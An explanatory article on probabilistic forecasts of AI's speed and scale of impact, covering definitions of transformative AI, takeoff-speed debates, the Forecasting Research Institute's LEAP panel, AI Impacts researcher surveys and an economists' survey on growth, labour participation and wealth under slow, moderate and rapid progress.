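# Probabilistic Forecasts of the Speed and Scale of AI's Impact on Society

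## What is forecast, and what the probabilities mean

Probabilistic forecasts of AI's impact on society estimate how likely AI is to change the economy, work and daily life by a given amount within a given time. A forecaster might put a 10% chance on the economy growing by 30% a year in the 2030s, or a 50% chance on AI outperforming most professionals by 2050. The estimates differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several growth scenarios, from a continuation of the historical trend of 2.07% a year to the 30% or more that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought possible by the end of the decade.

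The forecasts come from AI researchers, economists, company leaders, the general public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public the same questions.

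### Transformative AI and its rivals

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since taken the name Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. He accepted that this left a great deal to judgement, and added a more detailed version that AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

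- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- They could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main driver.

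Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, while older terms compare AI with human ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. "High-level machine intelligence" means AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. Karnofsky wanted a more inclusive term than any of these, because an AI that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did while remaining poor at most other things.

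This inclusiveness makes the definition vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that, even with Karnofsky's examples, it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. At Open Philanthropy itself, Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

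Forecasters have often dealt with this by replacing the historical comparison with a number. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a common version that requires AI to make the economy grow ten times faster or to automate a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. A number is easier to check, but it narrows the idea, since pervasive surveillance, for example, could remake a society without raising its growth rate. Wording also greatly affects the dates people give. In one large survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence.

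### Capability, adoption and impact

Capability is what AI systems can do, adoption is how widely people use them, and impact is what changes in the economy and society as a result. A laboratory may have a system that can do an accountant's work years before most firms use one, and firms may use it for years before the effects appear in national statistics. Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions and observe that computer scientists typically forecast capability while economists typically forecast economic change. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

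The lags between these stages have historically been long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Yet more than three years after the launch, Karger and colleagues still judged AI's effect on the overall economy hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

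They drew this distinction carefully in their own survey. They told respondents that the scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work might delay its use. They also counted a capability as achieved only if AI could match people on cost and reliability, so an expensive demonstration that worked one time in three would not qualify.

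### Speed

Speed and scale are separate questions. An extra percentage point of annual growth is easy to miss in any one year, but after seventy years it would make output about twice as large as it would otherwise have been, which is a slow but large change. A tool that most offices adopt within two years has a fast but modest effect if it gives output a single, permanent increase of 1%.

Forecasters divide speed into "timelines", meaning how soon a given kind of AI will arrive, and "takeoff", meaning how long the change lasts once it has begun. They give timelines as dates with probabilities attached. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* instead measures takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic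 value, and AI that can do all of them. Tom Davidson, who modelled this interval, estimated it at about three years.

Growth rates are a third way to express speed, since each corresponds to a doubling time. Output that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 35 years at 2% growth and 2.6 years at 30%. After a decade, the economy would be 22% larger at the lower rate and almost fourteen times as large at the higher one.

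Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by how quickly world output doubles. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff therefore requires growth of about 19% a year, some nine times the historical trend. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano considered a slow takeoff more likely than a fast one. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will probably make it first, and a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would already transform the economy.

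AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the test to estimates of past world output. Only two doublings appear to have happened without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, less certain because the records are sparse, fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC and coincides with the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution, the standard example of a large takeoff, is not one of the two, so it counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

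Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding proponent of fast takeoff, doubts that output would reflect the change in time. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an exchange of messages, he expected world GDP to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He thought regulation and slow institutions would keep weaker systems from having much economic effect, and that an AI strong enough to get around those obstacles would not need years of commerce to do so. As an example, he said that cutting the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour achieves little when design is no longer what delays vaccines.

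*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a less drastic difficulty, which is that AI can advance steadily and still be too small a part of the economy to raise total growth much until very late. Suppose that AI makes up 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is then about 3% in the first year, 11% in the second and 81% in the third. The first one-year doubling of output begins early in the third year, when output is only about a fifth higher than it was four years earlier. Under Christiano's test, this takeoff would not count as slow, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

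Many people who say "slow takeoff" mean that change will be smooth, without a sudden jump. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* points out that smooth change may well take less calendar time, because AI at each stage helps to produce the next. A forecast of "slow takeoff" is therefore hard to interpret until the forecaster gives a date, an interval or a growth rate.

### Scale

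The usual measure of scale is the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Statistical agencies publish it on a schedule, so forecasts can be checked against it. A common measure for work is the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who work or look for work, which is now about 62% in the United States. This rate falls when people give up looking for a job, whereas the unemployment rate leaves them out. But it also falls as a population ages, so a forecast of decline isn't necessarily a forecast that AI will displace workers.

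Neither figure covers everything people mean by a change in society. The statistician Nate Silver proposed a "technological Richter scale" for the broader judgement, and thezvi, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, reproduces his account of it. Silver borrowed two properties from the earthquake scale. It is logarithmic, so that each level stands for about ten times the force of the level below, and events at each higher level are correspondingly rarer. The lowest levels are for ideas that hardly leave their inventor's head. The upper half runs as follows:

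| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes, the VCR |
| 7 | One of the leading technologies of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press |
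| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

Agriculture is at level 9, so transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense would be at about level 9 or above. The scale's weakness is that people assign levels by judgment. Silver placed blockchain among the 7s, but thezvi thought this absurd, polled readers and moved it down to a low 6 at best. Two forecasters who both answer "level 8" may be imagining quite different worlds. Even so, the scale lets forecasters compare AI with technologies they already know, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, uses it to ask how large AI's effect will be by 2040.

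### Probability as a degree of belief

The percentages in these forecasts are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Forecasters can't calculate the chance of transformative AI by counting how often it has happened. One way to interpret a subjective probability is through betting. A person who gives an outcome a 10% probability would consider $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it occurs.

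Degrees of belief still have to obey the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives slow, moderate and rapid progress chances of 50%, 40% and 20%, which add up to 110% even though exactly one of them must happen. A forecaster willing to bet at those odds would pay $1.10 for three tickets, each worth $1 if its outcome occurs, and would lose ten cents whichever one did. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The rules require only that each person's probabilities be consistent with one another, so one person can give rapid progress 5% and another 60% without either breaking them.

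Forecasters can also hold a stated probability more or less firmly. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was at least 10%, and that he was fairly but not highly confident a thorough investigation would agree. He was highly confident only that such an investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

The rules matter most where a forecast has several steps. Suppose someone gives AI an 80% chance of reaching some capability by 2035, a 50% chance of wide adoption by 2040 if it does, and a 50% chance of a large economic effect if it is widely adopted. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. A person can therefore be confident about capability and doubtful about impact without contradicting themselves.

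The last two numbers in that chain are conditional forecasts, because each assumes that something else has happened. An unconditional forecast takes every possibility into account. Karger and colleagues asked for both kinds, along with each respondent's scenario weights, which are the probabilities they gave to slow, moderate and rapid progress. This let them separate disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about what would follow. A respondent's unconditional mean should equal the average of their conditional means, weighted by these probabilities. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a weight of 20%, and expects 4% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise, should report an unconditional mean of 2.4%. A headline could use either 4% or 2.4% to describe the same beliefs.

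The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert date of 2050 for AGI. Its demanding definition of AGI is a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The experts' conditional chance reached 75% by 2065, or 60% unconditionally, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% between those years, probably in the late 2050s. The unconditional figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

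The same forecast is also partly a forecast of opinion, because the event is that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This gives the question a definite resolution, but confusing a forecast of opinion with a forecast of the event itself can produce errors. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, needed revision after a mistake over a question that asked panelists to predict other panelists' answers. Suppose every panelist gives rapid progress a 30% chance, thinks moderate progress is more likely, and must name the single most likely scenario. Nobody will name rapid progress, so the correct forecast of its share of the answers is 0%, even though every panelist gives it a 30% chance of happening.

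### Medians, means and tails

One number cannot fully describe a forecast that includes several very different futures. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance of 2% annual growth and a 10% chance of 30% growth. The median, the value with half of the probability on either side, is 2%. The mean, which weights each outcome by its probability, is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. A reader who saw only the median would think the forecaster expects nothing unusual. The median would still be 2% if the chance of 30% growth rose to 49%.

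Compounding widens the gap. If either growth rate holds for ten years, output reaches 1.22 times or 13.8 times its starting level, and the probability-weighted average is about 2.5 times. Steady growth at the mean rate of 4.8% would yield only 1.6 times. The high-growth outcome, which has a 10% chance, accounts for more than half of the expected output after a decade.

Surveys add another ambiguity because they usually report the median across respondents. A group median of 2% could come from a hundred people who all hold the beliefs just described, or from ninety who are certain of 2% and ten who are certain of 30%. Everyone in the first group takes explosive growth seriously as a possibility, while nine in ten people in the second rule it out. Telling the groups apart requires each respondent's full probability distribution as well as the spread of answers across the group.

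## Surveys on how fast AI will advance and how much it will matter

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) measures both how uncertain each expert is and how much experts disagree. On many questions, panelists give a median and 25th and 75th percentiles, the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes 49% of the variation in these answers over the first three rounds to uncertainty within each expert's forecast and 51% to disagreement between experts. The disagreement can be very wide. For example, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

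### How the panel works

LEAP had 339 experts when the Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's first results in November 2025. They included heavily cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute chose them as the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer questions for comparison. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence services. The institute plans to run the panel for three years.

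LEAP's experts receive a new survey roughly every month, each on a different theme. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three, and together they wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. Some panelists miss a round. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. The mix of professions seems to matter little, since Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between the groups' forecasts.

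Most of the questions are about quantities that somebody will eventually measure. For instance, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Experts expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the same year. No official statistic tracks the overall level of AI capability, so the institute described three possible futures and asked panelists about them.

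### Three scenarios for the end of 2030

LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe only AI's capabilities and require AI to match people on cost and reliability, as do the scenarios that Karger and colleagues gave economists. LEAP compares AI's cost and reliability with those of human professionals in 2025.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can write literature reviews as well as an able PhD student but rarely finds a new and workable solution to a hard problem. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer service complaints, and plan and book a week's family holiday. It can produce a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's, but its novels need heavy rewriting. No car can drive everywhere without a human. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher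 in some modern homes, but they are slower than most people and need occasional guidance.

AI goes much further in the rapid scenario, writing novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompeting any human software engineer, independently developing new cures for cancer, and reducing years of research to days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) sums this up as AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The moderate scenario falls between the two.

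On average, experts gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The rapid scenario is closest to the claims of AI company leaders who predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues took the figures as evidence that most of the panel rejects such short timelines.

### The dispute over the scenarios

Within days of the launch, Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to both the scenarios and the way the institute had reported the answers. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Bouchard (2025) pointed out that panelists had only three options and that even the slowest assumed considerable progress. She thought the slow scenario described something close to AGI. To show that it was too advanced to be the lowest option, she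 noted that forecasters on Metaculus, whom she considered optimistic about AI, did not expect household robots like those in the scenario until mid-2032. She would have preferred a lowest option in which AI more or less stagnated until 2031, or improved only modestly.

Connacher Murphy, the lead author of the LEAP paper, replied that panelists had to pick the scenario that best matched events, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. He preferred to use few scenarios because longer surveys tire people and make their answers worse. He added that other questions in the survey allowed very low forecasts. He also reported that some people held the opposite view to Bouchard's and thought the slow scenario had already come true.

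One reader therefore thought the slow scenario described something close to AGI, while others thought it described AI in 2025. Murphy and colleagues themselves had summarised it as progress levelling off close to current capabilities. These differing interpretations are a more serious problem than the missing option, because two panelists who both give the slow scenario 28% may disagree about what AI will be able to do.

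Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, defended the question on other grounds. He argued that experts had given the slow scenario fairly little weight, which suggested that most of them did not find it too ambitious as a minimum. Bouchard answered that if they had given it 95%, someone could just as easily have argued that the framing had not influenced them. She was right that answers to one version of a question don't show how people would have answered another. Giving different versions to different panelists would show this, and Murphy said that the institute was already running tests of framing within LEAP.

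Bouchard's other objection was about what the percentages meant. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. It then published the average answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Bouchard compared this to mistaking a forecast that a candidate will receive 55% of the vote for a 55% chance that the candidate will win.

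The institute asked in this indirect way because no agency will ever announce which scenario came true. The panel can vote on it, however, and the institute can then reward the panelists who predicted the vote most accurately.

A predicted share equals a probability only under special conditions. If everyone on the panel will agree in 2030, a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance would expect an average of 23% of the panel to choose it, because the share would be 100% in 23% of cases and zero in the rest. But if the panel may split, an expected share of 23% is compatible with any chance from zero to 46% that at least half will choose rapid progress. The chance is zero if the forecaster is certain that the share will be 23%, and 46% if they see a 46% chance that exactly half will choose rapid progress and otherwise expect nobody to.

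Panelists may also have understood the task differently. Bouchard imagined someone who saw a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap to superintelligence and a 49% chance of no meaningful progress. She could not tell whether that person should answer 51% or 100%. An institute employee who had answered the survey but had not helped design it assured her that the figures were probabilities. The employee later admitted the mistake and took it as decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful.

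Murphy defended using the panel's vote but agreed in November that the published results should include the words "best matching". After the pseudonymous writer titotal also pressed the point, the institute went further, and by 2 December it had reworded both the paper and its announcement without changing the percentages. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

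### Equal weights and missing options

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people spread their probabilities too evenly over whatever categories a questioner lists, so the number of options a survey offers can affect its results. They called this bias partition dependence. They suggested that people start by giving every category the same weight, then adjust too little towards what they believe. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

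Suppose someone would, on reflection, give rapid progress a 5% chance, but their answer ends up halfway between that figure and an equal share of the probability for each scenario. With three scenarios, an equal share is 33%, so they answer about 19%. If the institute added a fourth scenario in which progress stalled, an equal share would fall to 25% and their answer to 15%, even though the rapid scenario and their view of it had stayed the same.

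LEAP's averages were 28%, 49% and 23%, so the experts did not simply give each scenario a third. Even so, the tendency towards equal shares would tend to raise the figure for any scenario that most people consider unlikely. It could also affect answers to the question on AI's importance by 2040, where panelists again divide 100% among listed categories.

### AI's standing among technologies by 2040

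That question uses Silver's technological Richter scale, and panelists give each level a probability. In the first round, in the summer of 2025, experts gave an average chance of 32% that AI would by 2040 be at least a "technology of the millennium", which is level 9. The public gave 22%. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, with these results:

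| AI's level by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or below (at most a technology of the decade) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 (technology of the century) | 35% | 34% |
| 9 (technology of the millennium) | 24% | 23% |
| 10 (technology of the epoch) | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave a combined chance of 35% to levels 9 and 10, which is roughly the chance of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense by 2040. They also gave 35% to the level that includes electricity, and nearly as much to all lower levels combined.

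Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both rounds, the average level expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. If each level stands for ten times the force of the one below, these are increases in force of about 60% and 150%. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% nine months later. Over the same period, the superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered it by more than one.

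In Wave 8, experts also put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 if it arrives before 2100, or about 20% unconditionally. This is lower than the 35% they gave to impact levels 9 and 10 by 2040. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from medians and the other from averages, which a few very high answers can raise. The forecasts are still consistent, since AI could match the printing press in importance well before it met the institute's demanding definition of AGI.

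The scale measures only the size of the effect. When the institute asked whether AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be good or bad, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. Experts were more pessimistic about personal life, and 68.4% thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

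### Life under slow and rapid progress

The two rounds that followed asked for conditional forecasts, in which panelists assumed that AI progress up to 2030 had been slow or rapid. The institute conducted Wave 9, on risks, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Wave 10, on benefits, ran until 7 July, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives its results. The median expert's answers to some of the questions were as follows:

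| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (about 2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 (now 79) | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 (nearly $21 billion in 2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
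| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A catastrophe here means an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute also asked about much smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such a disaster by 2050 at 62%, without assuming any scenario.

The forecasts for economic growth are surprisingly restrained, even in a scenario of rapid progress where AI could match or surpass the best humans by 2030. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. In this scenario, the median expert expects them to grow by 5% in 2050 and gives a one-in-ten chance to growth of 10% or more. For developing economies, which grew by 4.4% in 2025, the median forecast for 2050 was close to 6%. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to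 rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

In their explanations, panelists often cited obstacles that better AI would not remove. Many doubted that new treatments would be the main way to reduce deaths from tuberculosis or malaria, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. Hardly anyone expected happiness to change much. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6 in every scenario. Panelists noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed this average much.

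AI may not explain the whole gap between the two columns of the table. For example, a panelist who imagines rapid progress may also imagine looser regulation or greater rivalry between countries, and some of the extra risk in their forecast would then come from those conditions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

LEAP follows a selected panel, while an older series of surveys covers a broader group of AI researchers. Its forerunner was a questionnaire that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013, including participants in AI conferences and the field's most cited authors. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the 170 replies they received. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

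Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence first existing. The median answers were 10% and 75%, so most respondents expected superintelligence to follow within a generation but thought a sudden jump unlikely.

The research group AI Impacts began its surveys in 2016 and invited researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and estimate the chance that it would dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement, for example tenfold. In both 2016 and 2022, the median answers were 20% within two years of its arrival and 80% within thirty. Together, these medians put most of the probability on a large acceleration that begins between two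 and thirty years after high-level machine intelligence arrives.

In 2022 AI Impacts also presented respondents with the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, their improvements would speed up further improvements, and technological progress might become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. That is hard to reconcile with the 20% chance of a tenfold acceleration within two years unless many respondents expected the feedback to begin slowly. People may also find a mechanism more believable once somebody has spelled it out.

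The fourth and latest survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. AI Impacts defines this more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The time from the survey to that date fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, with the largest change in the year after ChatGPT's release.

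The survey asked other respondents when AI could automate every occupation, and their median answer was 2098, compared with 2116 in the 2023 survey. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the median by 56 years in the latest survey, about three times as far as eight years of progress in AI had moved it. This gap is puzzling because an occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Murphy disputes that the two are equivalent. AI Impacts has no clear explanation, although differences in the definitions and the format of the questions may account for part of the gap.

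Survey respondents also estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2024 the median estimate was 10%, up from 5% the year before. The average was 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher figures. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

### Who answers and how the questions affect the results

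AI Impacts sent its 2024 invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 responses. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried the field is. For example, if the 90% who did not reply would have put the chance of catastrophe at 5% on average, the average across everyone invited would be about 6% instead of 18%. There is no evidence that they would have answered this way, but such a low response rate could produce large errors in either direction.

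AI Impacts also thinks that its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the conferences it draws on. Those researchers know most about unreleased systems, but they also have money and reputations at stake in rapid progress, so including more of them might not make the forecasts more accurate. LEAP recruits company staff directly, but it favours prominent people, who aren't necessarily good forecasters. The superforecasters are therefore a useful check. They agreed with the experts on most questions and expected slightly less progress overall.

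Definitions can affect survey results even more than the choice of respondents does. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. By that definition, 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. LEAP's experts used a far more demanding definition and gave a median date of 2050.

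In the Cybernews survey, 66% of the researchers thought AGI existed or was at most five years away, but 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, while others may have answered each question without considering the other.

The format of the answer can affect forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Bouchard cited a 2023 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered as a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Murphy replied that very small probabilities are particularly hard to express, and that the result shouldn't count against every survey question. That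 is a fair defense of estimates such as the share of work hours that AI will assist. It is a weaker defense of estimates of catastrophe, because many forecasters do have very small probabilities in mind for those.

Forecasts of even ordinary quantities can depend on the information given with the question. When LEAP's panelists forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of work hours by 2030, the institute had told them the current figure was 2%. A later version of that figure's source gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panelists thought they were predicting a ninefold rise, but the rise from the revised estimate was just over fourfold. If they had reasoned in multiples, the higher starting point would have led them to a much higher forecast.

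Changes over time are often more informative than any single result, because a misleading question may skew answers by a similar amount each time it is asked. LEAP is better suited to measuring change because it can compare the same people's answers to the same question, while AI Impacts draws on a new set of authors for each survey. Both series show expectations moving towards earlier or larger effects, which is consistent with AI having repeatedly outpaced forecasts. In a small example from Wave 8, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR reported a model that could manage tasks of 3.1 hours.

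## Economists' forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid progress

Economists make up less than a quarter of LEAP's experts, but Karger and colleagues made them the main group in their own survey because they considered economists best placed to forecast the economy as a whole. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. They gave unconditional forecasts and forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030.

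### How the survey worked

The researchers found economists through publications on AI, growth and technological change, speaker lists of conferences on AI and the economy, and staff lists of the hundred highest-ranked economics institutions. They also invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. Of the other economists in the sample, 43 work on growth and technological change and 24 on AI. The AI experts are 27 research and engineering staff from AI companies and 25 policy researchers from American think tanks.

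The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours, superforecasters earned $60 an hour, and members of the public received a flat $30 or $40. The researchers also offered prizes of $100 to $500 for the most insightful written explanations.

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) completed the survey. The researchers then removed people who did not meet their criteria, which left a sample of 121. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced, more often male and more often European than those invited. North Americans made up 35% of the participants but 55% of the economists invited.

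Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to economists from underrepresented continents and levels of experience. The correction made the growth forecasts a little more cautious and the forecasts for labour force participation more extreme. But it can't correct for any differences of opinion between economists who will spend a working day on a survey about AI and colleagues of the same age and continent who ignored the invitation.

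The researchers then checked each person's answers for contradictions, such as scenario probabilities that did not add up to 100% or an unconditional forecast that did not fit the conditional ones. They invited people to revise answers that failed a check. If someone did not, the researchers discarded or kept the forecast depending on which check it had failed. The group results changed little.

Each economist gave a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile for growth. For the main results, the researchers took the median of each number across respondents, so the published range runs from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile. This range shows how uncertain a typical economist is. The researchers also fitted a curve to each person's three numbers and averaged the curves. The resulting "pooled" distributions are wider because they include disagreement between economists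 as well as each one's uncertainty.

### The weights on the three scenarios

The slow and rapid scenarios are much the same as LEAP's. In the moderate scenario, AI is an effective collaborator. Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days, robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive wherever a human can.

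| Average weight | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The AI experts gave rapid progress a probability only two percentage points higher than the economists did. Differences within each group were much larger. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The middle half of their answers for the rapid scenario ranged from 6.7% to 20%. As in LEAP, the researchers asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, so the probabilities are partly forecasts of the panel's opinion.

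### Growth, work and wealth

In the economists' median forecasts below, the growth figures are annual averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, and the wealth figures are the share held by the richest tenth of households.

| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
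| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2030 | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

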